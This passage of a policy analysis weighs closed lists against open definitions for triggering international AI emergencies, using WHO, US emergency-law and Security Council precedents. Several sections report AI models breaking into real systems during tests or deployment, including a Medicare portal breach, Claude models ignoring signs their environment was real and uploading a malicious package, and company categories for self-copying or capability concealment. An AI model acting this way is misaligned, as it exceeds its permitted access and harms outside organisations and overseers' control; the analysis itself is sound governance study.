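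The threshold also depends heavily on how rare real emergencies are. More than a quarter of the events in the study were of international concern, because the researchers started from a catalogue of notable diseases. An AI body would presumably receive far more trivial reports. Suppose it looked at 1,000 incidents in a year, five of which were real emergencies, and the general test and the invented list performed at the same rates as above. The general test would raise about 617 false alarms and the list about 39. The general test would catch on average only one or two more of the five emergencies, so a miss would have to be about 380 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify using it. That may well be true if a false alarm is a report that an official can close in an hour, but it is very unlikely if a false alarm causes any disruption.

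Two uncertainties could shift these thresholds a long way. First, the arithmetic treats all misses as equally bad, but the events a list misses may be the worst, because nobody foresaw them or prepared for them. Second, it counts every report of an event that came to nothing as a mistake. Some of the 80 events may have come to nothing because doctors reacted quickly, in which case the alarm was useful.

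### How quickly AI lists go out of date

The invented list has fixed entries, but the dangers of AI change, so a list that catches 30 of 46 emergencies today might catch 20 in a few years. The best evidence on how fast a list goes out of date comes from AI companies, which publish frameworks listing the dangerous capabilities they test for. Twelve companies have adopted such frameworks since 2023. They matter to treaty drafters because lawmakers have already borrowed from them. The frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

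OpenAI and Google made opposite decisions about similar dangers within five months. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped testing specifically for persuasion, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In September 2025 Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own list. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines this as a model's power to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in severe harm. The two categories are not identical, but they overlap a good deal. A treaty drafted in the summer of 2025 might have included manipulation or left it out, depending on which company's experts advised the drafters.

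OpenAI's rule for choosing entries may explain part of the difference. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Harm from persuasion tends to build up slowly and is hard to measure, so it could easily fail these conditions. They seem reasonable for deciding what a company should test, and rather good for an international list, but they would exclude many slow harms, which some governments will regard as the ones that matter.

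OpenAI also added categories in April 2025 for models that could copy themselves or conceal what they can do. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions, the first published in May 2024 and the latest in April 2026. The latest adds a lower tier of "tracked" capabilities so that the company can spot less extreme risks sooner. Anthropic first published its policy in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Some of these revisions changed procedures or promises rather than the dangers covered. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 include provisions for updating them, so the companies themselves expect their lists to go out of date.

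Biological weapons and cyberattacks have stayed on OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's lists of dangers throughout. Most changes to the lists concern what a model might do on its own or how it might influence people's opinions. A treaty list limited to the stable entries would go out of date slowly, but it would omit most of what specialists have begun to worry about since 2023.

An entry can also become outdated while its subject stays the same. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, as the "foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" that framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety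 rules after the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI made the change because a forthcoming model, Astra, seemed to be near the framework's highest level of cyber risk, and because an unreleased OpenAI model had, during testing, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's list already included cyberattacks, but the company was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. An international list that included cyberattacks could also fail because of a mistaken assumption. If its drafters assumed that only released models carry out attacks, the wording would exclude the breach at Hugging Face.

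Astra also shows what happens when a model meets a listed capability trigger. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold, meaning that with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The threshold worked as designed within the company, because OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before release and before anyone was hurt. It would have been a poor trigger for declaring an international emergency, because every later model of similar ability would meet it too.

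Companies can rewrite their lists of AI dangers whenever they like, whereas a treaty needs the agreement of its members, so the companies' revisions are a poor guide to how fast a treaty would adapt. They do give a fair idea of how often its list would need a serious review, which is about once a year.

### Four events of 2026

The eight-gate framework has been applied to ten past incidents, but several newer ones have occurred in 2026. Four of these show where a closed list and an open definition would give different results. The closed list here is the hypothetical one with four entries: theft of a leading model, AI help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack by AI on essential services, and loss of control. The open definition is Truby's. No official body has classified these events. The sorting is illustrative, and reasonable people could place at least two of them differently.

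| Event | Four-entry list | Truby's definition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal (June) | Probably no emergency | No emergency |
| Claude models enter real systems during tests (disclosed July to September) | Probably no emergency | Probably no emergency, with one close call |
| Critical flaws in PHP (October) | No emergency | Emergency, at least for the first few days |
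| Technology outages in the United States (November) | No emergency | Possible for a day or two, on suspicion |

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). A statistics portal is hardly an essential service, and nobody lost medical care. The hypothetical "loss of control" entry is a closer fit, but it requires that the operators "cannot readily stop" the system. A lawyer could argue either way about a breach the operators have not yet noticed, because they can't stop it without knowing about it but could stop it immediately if they knew.

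Under Truby's definition, the breach clearly arose from AI and crossed a border, but the harm was not severe. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese condemned the incident but called its direct effects minor. The two designs give the same answer, which seems right. The failure was in notification. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that officials were furious that OpenAI took months to disclose the breach. Hollingworth (2026) added in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might also have been affected. In June, an official who knew this could not have been sure that the harm was minor. A duty to report within 24 hours, as in health law, could have let the Australian government start finding out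 much earlier.

Anthropic's case was in some ways more worrying. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

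None of the four entries clearly covers these incidents. The targets were not essential services, and there is no sign that the testers struggled to stop the models once they knew what was happening. Truby's definition does cover harm from the "development" of AI, which includes testing. The uploaded package comes closest to meeting the rest of the definition, since people in any country could have downloaded it, and the severity of the threat would depend on how many did. An official would have had to get that number from the repository before deciding.

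Each of these incidents falls short of an emergency, but together they look more serious. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported incidents at two other developers similar to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Four leading companies found within a few months that their models would attack real organisations during tests. Neither the list nor Truby's definition gives an official a clear way to declare an emergency over a pattern of small events. Among the mixed designs, the eight-gate framework has a gate that would treat incidents with the same root cause as one incident.

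Drafters working today would presumably add an entry for "intrusion by an AI system into systems that its operator has no permission to enter". It would be a sensible entry for notification but a bad one for declarations, because it would have produced around ten emergencies in 2026, most of them over by the time anyone heard of them. Drafters naturally write lists around the previous year's events, and this entry would be much more useful for recognising another Medicare breach than for recognising whatever happens in 2028.

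Closed-list and open-ended criteria clearly differ in the case of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites.

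The closed list would not have covered this case, because nobody had carried out an attack with AI and the models had been helping defenders. Truby's definition fits rather well, since the flaws were extraordinary, they threatened severe harm in every country at once, and no government could have repaired the world's websites alone. The fit is weakest on causation, because people had written the faulty code and AI had only found the mistakes. An objector could argue that the danger did not arise from the use of AI.

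It is harder to say whether the list would have missed something that mattered. By 26 October attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). An expert panel might later call the episode a false alarm, but thousands of organisations had rushed to install the fixes or restrict their sites, which may be why the attacks did not spread. An international declaration advising everyone to update at once would have had little downside and might have helped. Ordering AI companies to suspend the models that had found the flaws would have been a serious mistake, because defenders needed those models.

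The November outages are the best argument for the list. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. The AP did describe an indirect connection, since organisations are hurrying to repair flaws that AI has found, and hurried repairs can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such repairs.

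Truby's definition allows governments to act when AI is only a suspected cause, and many people did suspect it that week. The definition's other elements would probably have prevented a declaration, since most of the harm was inside the United States, which could cope. But if similar failures had hit a few smaller countries at the same time, an official relying on suspicion could easily have declared an AI emergency over a run of ordinary faults and a few bad software updates. Under the closed list, the official would have had to show that an AI system had attacked something, which nobody could have done.

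## Whether an open-ended mandate expands over time

Critics of open-ended standards fear mandate creep, the gradual use of a power for matters beyond those it was granted for. If officials could declare an AI emergency over a week of ordinary outages, one of them eventually probably would. Suppose terrorists attack a city with a pathogen that AI helped them design, and governments, with another such attack in mind, let an international body declare an emergency over any "extraordinary event with serious cross-border risk". Three years later, fake videos disrupt elections on two continents, and the body declares an emergency over AI disinformation. It then declares one over mass lay-offs in call centres, which AI has plainly caused in dozens of countries. By the tenth year, it declares one over a faulty software update at an airline booking company. Each event arguably fits the test, though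 no parliament voted to extend the power to such cases.

A mandate can also grow without covering any new subject, if declarations last longer or the body attaches stronger measures to them. An AI body that declared emergencies only over stolen models, but kept each in force for ten years and began ordering companies to hand over their data, would be a much bigger problem than one that declared emergencies over lay-offs but could only give advice.

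Using an open-ended power on a new subject does not always expand the mandate. Governments wrote the general test in the International Health Regulations to cover diseases not yet discovered, so WHO used the power as intended when it declared an emergency over COVID-19. No AI body has such a power, so the evidence has to come from other fields, where the use of similar powers has varied widely.

### Nine health emergencies

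The Director-General of WHO has declared nine PHEICs since 2007.

| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | August 2010 | 15 months |
| Polio | May 2014 | In force | Over 12 years so far |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 2014 | March 2016 | 20 months |
| Zika and linked birth defects | February 2016 | November 2016 | 10 months |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | July 2019 | June 2020 | 11 months |
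| COVID-19 | January 2020 | May 2023 | 39 months |
| Mpox | July 2022 | May 2023 | 10 months |
| Mpox, new variant in Africa | August 2024 | September 2025 | 13 months |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | May 2026 | Apparently in force | Over 6 months so far |

All nine emergencies that WHO has declared concern viruses. The definition of an emergency would also allow a declaration over a chemical leak or a release of radiation, but WHO did not even convene an Emergency Committee for the Fukushima nuclear accident, the chemical attacks in Syria or the cholera epidemic in Haiti. The Zika declaration departed most from the usual subject matter, because it concerned clusters of birth defects and nerve disorders that scientists only suspected the virus of causing, though they later turned out to be right. The subject matter has hardly grown in seventeen years. If anything, critics have more often accused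 WHO of declaring too late or not at all than of overreaching.

Declarations have become more frequent, with one in the first five years and eight in the nearly thirteen since. But the pace has been fairly steady since 2014, at about two every three years, and more dangerous outbreaks may explain part of the increase.

The seven emergencies that have ended lasted a median of 13 months, but the polio emergency has lasted more than twelve years. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* records that the Director-General extended the polio recommendations again in May 2026, after the committee's 45th meeting. The committee met for the 46th time on 30 September, according to *Polio* (2026) on the British travel-health site TravelHealthPro. Under the IHR's limit of two annual Assemblies, the polio recommendations should have ended in May 2015. The COVID-19 recommendations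 outlasted the same limit by about two years. WHO presumably treats each renewal as a fresh finding that the emergency exists, which would satisfy the limit's wording but defeat much of its purpose.

The polio emergency remains in force because the virus still circulates and ending the declaration might look like giving up on eradication. An emergency over a stolen AI model would probably persist too, since nobody could verify that the thieves' copies were all gone. An official who ended it would be blamed if a copy turned up later, but would avoid that risk by renewing it.

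The measures attached to a declaration have grown only through the 2024 amendments, which created the higher tier of "pandemic emergency" and which each government could reject. When the Director-General declared the latest Ebola emergency, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) stated that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for the higher tier. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reported the same finding in August. WHO (2026) updated its recommendations for the outbreak in late November.

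### The call for a climate emergency

People outside WHO have tried to widen its power to declare health emergencies. In October 2023, Abbasi, Ali and colleagues (2023) argued in *Time to treat the climate and nature crisis as one indivisible global health emergency* that climate change and the loss of nature qualify for a declaration. The lead writers edit leading medical journals, and more than 200 journals published the editorial. BMJ Group (2023) announced the editors' support for a petition for WHO to act at the World Health Assembly in May 2024.

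The editorial conceded that neither crisis is sudden or unexpected, but called both serious and unusual. This shows how easily thoughtful people can fit a slow global problem into a general test. Similar reasoning would let job losses from AI meet a test that required only an "extraordinary" event.

WHO did not declare climate change an emergency. Its Assembly passed a resolution on climate change and health in May 2024 and adopted a global action plan a year later, so WHO took up the subject in its ordinary work. According to WHO, an independent commission convened by its European office repeated the call for an emergency declaration in May 2026. The Director-General has still not acted on it.

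The definition of a PHEIC probably helped him refuse, because it requires a risk "through the international spread of disease". Heat and floods make people ill, but they do not spread from person to person as the phrase suggests. An AI text would need an equally specific phrase, and "arising from AI" is much looser. The limited effect of a declaration may also have mattered. WHO's *Here we have a catastrophic event* (2026), an interview with its European climate representative, claims in its introduction that a declaration would "trigger binding obligations on WHO Member States". That overstates the effect, since WHO's emergency recommendations are advice. If a declaration bound governments to cut emissions, campaigners would have pressed harder for one, and oil-exporting countries would have fought harder against it.

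### American emergencies

Emergency declarations in the United States have much stronger legal consequences. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president's declaration unlocks special powers in more than a hundred other laws. The most used of these laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, allows a president to freeze assets and block trade. It applies when there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes at least substantially from abroad.

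Congress wrote the National Emergencies Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop an earlier expansion of emergency powers. In *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a study for Congress, Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) trace that expansion to a 1917 law on trading with wartime enemies, which Congress extended to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s. Presidents then used it for Cold War sanctions, limits on foreign investment by American companies and, in 1971, a tariff on imports. Congressional investigators later found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. The new laws required presidents to report to Congress and decide each year whether to renew each emergency.

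Emergencies under the US International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) have also grown in number and scope. Casey and colleagues counted 69 by January 2024, of which 39 were still in force, and found that they often lasted nearly a decade. Presidents first aimed them at foreign governments and later at terrorists, hackers and people associated with the International Criminal Court. The number in force has climbed steadily since the mid-1980s, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations between November 1979 and January 2026, or about two a year, including some made without IEEPA. At least 47 of these were in force in June 2026, going by the status given for each. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

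Renewing a US national emergency has become routine paperwork. One emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because President Obama had signed the previous renewal in January 2017, two months before it was due, and his successor's staff kept to the usual date in March. Ending an emergency against a president's wishes has also become harder, because since a Supreme Court ruling in the 1980s Congress has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

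Two entries on the Brennan list already involve AI. The first is the emergency President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign hacking. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on that emergency to direct officials to draft rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training powerful models, whether or not those customers had hacked anyone. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The second is the emergency Biden declared in August 2023 over the progress of "countries of concern", in practice China, in advanced chips, quantum computing and AI. It restricts American investment there and was still in force in June 2026. This is close to the case of the cheap foreign model that alarms a rival, except that a national government declared the emergency and could enforce it.

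Presidents were more restrained outside IEEPA, at least until recently. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) counts only five such declarations before 2019, all of them over sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall, although there was no sudden crisis at the border. The text of the law had not changed, so the earlier restraint must have come mostly from custom. The Brennan list has nine declarations between 20 January and 30 July 2025. A New York Times analysis, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review (2025), found an average of about seven per four-year term since 1981.

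### The tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump also became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. He imposed them on Canada, Mexico and China over illegal drugs, and on nearly every other trading partner over the US trade deficit. IEEPA requires an "unusual and extraordinary" threat, and a deficit that has lasted for decades is hard to describe that way. The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs by six votes to three on 20 February 2026, but not on that ground.

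The ruling depended on which measures the law allows. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" imports, and the government argued that a tariff is a form of regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), the majority observed that "regulate" appears in the law with eight other verbs, such as "block", "nullify" and "prohibit", none of which involves raising money. It reasoned that, with a list that specific, Congress would have mentioned tariffs if it had meant to allow them. Three of the six justices in the majority added that Congress would have spoken clearly before giving away so large a power. The dissenters thought that tariffs fell within the plain meaning of "regulate", and pointed out that a court had read the word that way in 1975, under the old wartime law.

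This seems the most useful episode in the American record for anyone drafting an AI treaty. The open-ended trigger did not prevent a declaration over a chronic trade deficit, but the list of permitted measures did limit what the president could do with it. That took a year. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their own decisions, so the government kept collecting them. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a campaign group's summary, puts the total collected at more than $130 billion and notes that the administration imposed replacement tariffs under another law within hours of losing the case. On 24 March, a month after that loss, the president renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year.

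The American comparison probably exaggerates the danger that an international body's mandate would expand. A president has customs officers and banks to carry out orders, whereas an AI body would depend on governments that could ignore it. It would also answer to many states with opposing interests, instead of one legislature that the president's party often controls. But there might be no court to stop it.

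### The Security Council and disease

The UN Security Council has the broadest trigger. It can act on any "threat to the peace", a phrase the UN Charter does not define, and can impose sanctions or authorise force. If open wording and severe consequences were enough to make a mandate expand, the Council's should have expanded enormously.

The Security Council's treatment of disease has varied. In July 2000 it adopted Resolution 1308 on HIV/AIDS, its first on a health issue. The Council said that the pandemic, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security", and dealt mainly with prevention and training for peacekeepers. In September 2014, in Resolution 2177, it declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security, which it had never said of a disease. Even then, it imposed no sanctions, but called on governments to send help and lift travel restrictions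 that were isolating the affected countries.

COVID-19 killed several hundred times as many people as that Ebola outbreak, yet the Council described it in weaker terms. A dispute between China and the United States, largely over whether to mention WHO, delayed a resolution for more than three months. The resolution, adopted in July 2020, called the pandemic "likely to endanger" peace and demanded a ceasefire in the conflicts on the Council's agenda. In December 2021, Russia vetoed a draft, supported by twelve of the fifteen members, that would have added climate change to the Council's regular work.

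The UN Security Council's mandate expanded in response to terrorism. On 28 September 2001, Resolution 1373 required every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism and to freeze terrorists' assets. The Council had normally imposed duties to deal with a particular conflict or country, but these duties were tied to neither. They have no end date and still apply. All five permanent members supported the resolution.

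The veto has limited the growth of the Security Council's mandate, but only in directions that a permanent member disliked. An AI emergency council on which the United States and China each had a veto, as in the draft superintelligence agreement, would probably behave similarly. It would be very unlikely to stretch its mandate to cover an American or Chinese company's product, but it might stretch it quite far to cover a small country's open model that worried both, and the veto would not protect that country.

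### Lists grow too

Supporters of open standards reply that closed lists also expand, and the UN drug conventions are good evidence. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances listed 32 substances when governments adopted it in 1971. It now lists more than 150, including several dozen added since 2015, mostly synthetic drugs. Governments have also added substances to the 1961 convention on narcotics such as opium and heroin.

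Adding a substance to the UN drug schedules is more transparent than changing how a mandate is interpreted. A WHO expert committee reviews the substance, and then the 53 governments on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote. Each schedule has set controls, so anyone can see what has changed and which controls will apply. But substances are rarely removed. In December 2020 the Commission voted 27 to 25 to move cannabis out of the strictest category of the 1961 convention, but cannabis remained under international control.

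The list has also lagged behind the market. Governments have reported more than 1,000 new psychoactive substances to the UN, because a chemist can alter a molecule slightly and produce a drug that is not on any schedule. In 2019 China responded at home by banning fentanyl-related substances as a class, which added a general clause to a list of individual drugs. Developers can alter an AI model much more easily than chemists can alter a drug, so an AI list that named particular models or techniques would face the same problem.

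While the drug schedules grew, the disease list in the old health regulations shrank from six entries to three. The most likely explanation is that the additions burdened different people. A government that voted to list a new disease might later have to report its own cases and lose trade, whereas listing a new synthetic drug mostly burdens smugglers. Alcohol and tobacco kill far more people than most of the listed substances, but they are not on the drug schedules, and they are legal industries in most of the countries that vote. An AI list would probably gain entries quickly if they burdened criminals or other countries' companies, but would gain hardly any that burdened the leading developers at home.

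### What the growing powers have in common

The wording of the trigger explains little about how often emergencies are declared. WHO may act on an "extraordinary event" and an American president on an "unusual and extraordinary threat", yet WHO has declared nine emergencies in seventeen years, while presidents have declared about two a year for nearly half a century. The adjectives seem to have almost no effect, though the WHO definition's reference to the spread of disease has probably helped to keep climate change outside its scope.

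The power an official gains by declaring an emergency better explains whether the mandate expands. A president who declares one under IEEPA can freeze a foreign company's assets the same day. A Director-General who declares one can issue advice, and the affected government usually objects. When Congress replaced the earlier US law in 1977, it tightened the checks but left most of the consequences of a declaration as they were, and emergencies multiplied again. Checks matter when somebody with an opposing interest can easily use them, as a permanent member of the Security Council can. Yearly renewal by the same office that declared the emergency is a very weak check.

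This pattern rests on four or five cases, and in most of them the consequences and the checks vary together, so nobody can say confidently how much each contributes. Duration is the exception and has grown under almost every design. The emergencies declared over polio and the Iranian hostage crisis, Resolution 1373 and the drug schedules have little in common except that ending each would have required someone to make a decision they had little to gain from.

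An AI emergency body that could only give advice would probably resemble WHO and be slow to take up new subjects. If it could order shutdowns, governments would press it to use that power on whatever worried them most that year, and the American record would be the better guide. In that case, a closed list of permitted measures looks like better protection than a closed list of qualifying events. The drafters could leave the trigger open and still rule out measures such as permanent bans or the seizure of model weights.

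AI differs from all these precedents in that the share of outages, frauds and lay-offs involving it rises every year, whereas the share of illnesses that spread between people changes slowly. A phrase such as "arising from AI" would therefore cover more events in the tenth year than in the first, even if officials read it just as strictly. Drafters could partly offset this by requiring that the harm would not have happened, or not on the same scale, without AI. That would exclude the booking company's faulty update but not the lay-offs, so the text might also require that the harm began or sharply worsened within the past few months. The wheat crisis would pass both tests.

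## Whether declarations become political under either design

Officials have to apply an emergency text however narrowly it is worded, and governments with something to lose will press them. They might declare an emergency that the facts do not support, perhaps because a powerful government wants to damage a rival, or decline to declare a real one because the affected government would lose trade or prestige. Critics of open-ended standards worry most about false declarations, but in health emergencies, complaints about WHO have mostly concerned refused or delayed declarations.

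A decision is political here if it rests on something other than whether the event meets the legal test. The motive may be selfish, such as protecting a tourist season, or kind, such as sparing patients from stigma. In six outbreaks WHO declined to declare an emergency, hesitated, or went against most of its advisers.

| Outbreak | What the Emergency Committee did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MERS, a new coronavirus, 2013–15 | Met ten times and never advised a declaration | No declaration |
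| Ebola, West Africa, 2014 | First met on 6–7 August, over four months after WHO reported the outbreak, and was in favour | Declared in August 2014 |
| Yellow fever, 2016 | Met twice and was against | No declaration |
| Ebola, eastern Congo, 2018–19 | Was against three times, then in favour on 17 July 2019 | Declared in July 2019 |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Split on 22–23 January, in favour on 30 January | Declared on 30 January |
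| Mpox, 2022 | 11 to 3 against in June, 9 to 6 against in July | Declared on 23 July |

### Two Ebola outbreaks

In March 2014 Guinea reported 49 cases of Ebola, and the disease soon spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. When the Emergency Committee first met, in August, it found that the outbreak met every legal condition. The delay came from the Director-General, who alone can convene the committee. In March 2015 the Associated Press reported, from internal WHO documents, that staff had raised a possible declaration two months before it came, and that senior officials had worried it might anger the affected governments, hurt their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. This is the clearest evidence of a political delay in WHO's record. Because the committee had not yet met, there was no vote or statement for anyone to criticise at the time.

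Some of the reasons for caution were legitimate. Siedner, Gostin and colleagues (2015), in *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies*, accept that a premature declaration can damage fragile governments, misdirect scarce money and prompt border closures that hinder the response. They still conclude that waiting to declare an emergency probably did more harm in the Ebola epidemic, which had killed nearly 9,000 people by early 2015.

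When Ebola broke out in eastern Congo in 2018, the Director-General convened the committee within months. At its third meeting, on 14 June 2019, the committee called the outbreak extraordinary, accepted that cases in Uganda amounted to international spread, and asked other countries for more money. It still advised against a declaration, partly because it doubted that formal recommendations would improve the response. A month later, after a case in Goma, a city of two million people, it recommended a declaration. One of its reasons was that the world needed to "take notice and redouble our efforts".

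The committee had thus opposed a declaration because it would do little good, then supported one because it would do some, though neither reason is in the legal definition. According to *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, the regulations allow the committee to consider only the legal criteria when it advises on whether an emergency exists. The Congo dispute fed a longer argument about whether the power to declare is technical or political, which the legal scholar David Fidler took up in a 2019 article.

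### COVID-19 and mpox

The committee on COVID-19 first met on 22 January 2020 and held a vote that ended in the first publicly known tie. WHO said it had too little information from China to decide. The next day the members were still almost equally divided and concluded that it was too early to declare an emergency. By 30 January the virus was spreading between people outside China, and the committee agreed on a declaration.

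Youngmee Jee, a South Korean member, later explained the first outcome by saying that a declaration requires the members' consensus (Jee (2020), in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*). The regulations do not require consensus, since the committee only advises. The 15 members came from 13 countries, including China. They serve as experts, not as delegates of their countries, but if any committee habitually waits for consensus, a few members can delay a declaration, whatever their reasons.

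In June 2022, WHO's emergency committee on mpox leaned 11 to 3 against a declaration, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus accepted its advice, according to WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022). In July the members split nine to six against, but Tedros declared an emergency anyway on 23 July, when WHO had reports of more than 16,000 cases from 75 countries and territories, and five deaths.

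At that day's press conference (WHO 2022), Tedros said that the members had only gone round the table to compare positions, without a formal vote. He called himself a tie-breaker, though the members had split nine to six. Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, said that the Director-General was not going against the committee, because it had reached no consensus. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, a study of committee statements, counts the declaration as the first time a Director-General overruled a committee. Tedros treated the lack of consensus as leaving him free to declare an emergency, although in January 2020 a lack of consensus had led to no declaration.

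Members on both sides of the mpox committee went beyond the legal test, although WHO's lawyers had reminded them of it beforehand. According to WHO's (2022) meeting report, opponents feared that a declaration would increase stigma against gay and bisexual men, especially in countries that criminalise homosexuality, and would create needless demand for vaccines. Supporters hoped for more money and political commitment, and some felt a moral duty to a community that had suffered in the early years of AIDS. The declaration seems defensible, because the disease had spread quickly to dozens of countries that had never seen it. But few people had died, so a member could doubt in good faith that the event was extraordinary.

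### Which failure is more common

The most serious charge that WHO made a declaration for improper reasons concerns the 2009 influenza pandemic. When the pandemic turned out milder than feared, critics alleged that experts with ties to drug companies had encouraged the alarm. WHO had kept the committee members' names secret, which made the charge harder to answer. A later review found no evidence of wrongdoing, but the episode still led governments to stop tying their national plans to WHO's influenza alert levels. *To tier or not to tier* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) describes this as a backlash against WHO's expanded authority.

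The record contains one serious accusation of a false alarm and one contested declaration, compared with five outbreaks in which critics wanted WHO to act sooner or to act at all. Hindsight may exaggerate the difference. Neither MERS nor yellow fever became a global crisis, so those refusals may have been right. Delays can also have nonpolitical causes, such as limited data. Still, officials always have a reason to wait, because a declaration immediately hurts one identifiable government, while its benefits go to many countries that do not yet know they are in danger.

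### Committee reasoning against the legal test

In *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) read all 66 statements the committees issued between 2009 and early 2020, covering nine events. They looked for the three parts of the definition of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC): extraordinariness, international spread and the need for coordination. Committees often did not explain which parts an event had met.

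The sharpest contrast is between Zika and yellow fever, both in 2016. At its first meeting, the Zika committee advised a declaration without mentioning a risk of international spread or a need for coordination. The yellow fever committee found a risk of spread and a need for more international support, but advised against a declaration. Committees called H1N1 influenza and Zika extraordinary partly because little was known about the viruses. They never applied that word to MERS or, in the statements studied, to COVID-19, though scientists had even less experience of both. Committees counted the pilgrimage to Mecca as a risk of spread for polio but not for MERS, a disease centred on Saudi Arabia.

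Mullen and colleagues left out the press conferences, where WHO sometimes explained more, so the statements may make the committees look more erratic than they were. The paper recommends that each committee go through the three criteria in order and give its evidence, and that WHO add global health lawyers to the committees, which had lacked them.

The later study of 101 statements, which runs to November 2023, found the same inconsistency but also some improvement. Statements from before COVID-19 averaged 1,020 words, and those since then 2,992. The mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria at length, but it did not go through them again when WHO ended that emergency in May 2023. The COVID-19 committee justified one renewal partly by the need to "maintain global attention", which is not a legal criterion.

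Experts who apply a vague test to very different diseases will disagree even without pressure, so none of this proves that governments pressured anyone. But if a government did pressure a committee, outsiders would have trouble detecting it, since the result would look much like the usual inconsistency.

### How politics enters a list

A list would have removed some of this discretion. If the regulations had obliged WHO to declare an emergency whenever Ebola spread from one country to another, it would have had to declare one in West Africa in the spring of 2014, about four months earlier than it did, and one in Congo in June 2019 instead of July. Officials could not have weighed the pilgrimage or how governments would react. The same list would not have required a declaration for COVID-19 in January 2020, because the disease was new.

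The list would also have given governments a much stronger reason to hide the second country's cases, just as some hid cholera under the old regulations. WHO published each report in a weekly bulletin, and other governments then took measures against the reporting country, so some countries kept quiet to avoid sanctions, as the epidemiologist David Heymann told a conference (Osterhaus, Russell and MacKenzie (2023), in *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit*). WHO did not have to decide whether cholera was serious, so a worried government was better off hiding the diagnosis than lobbying WHO.

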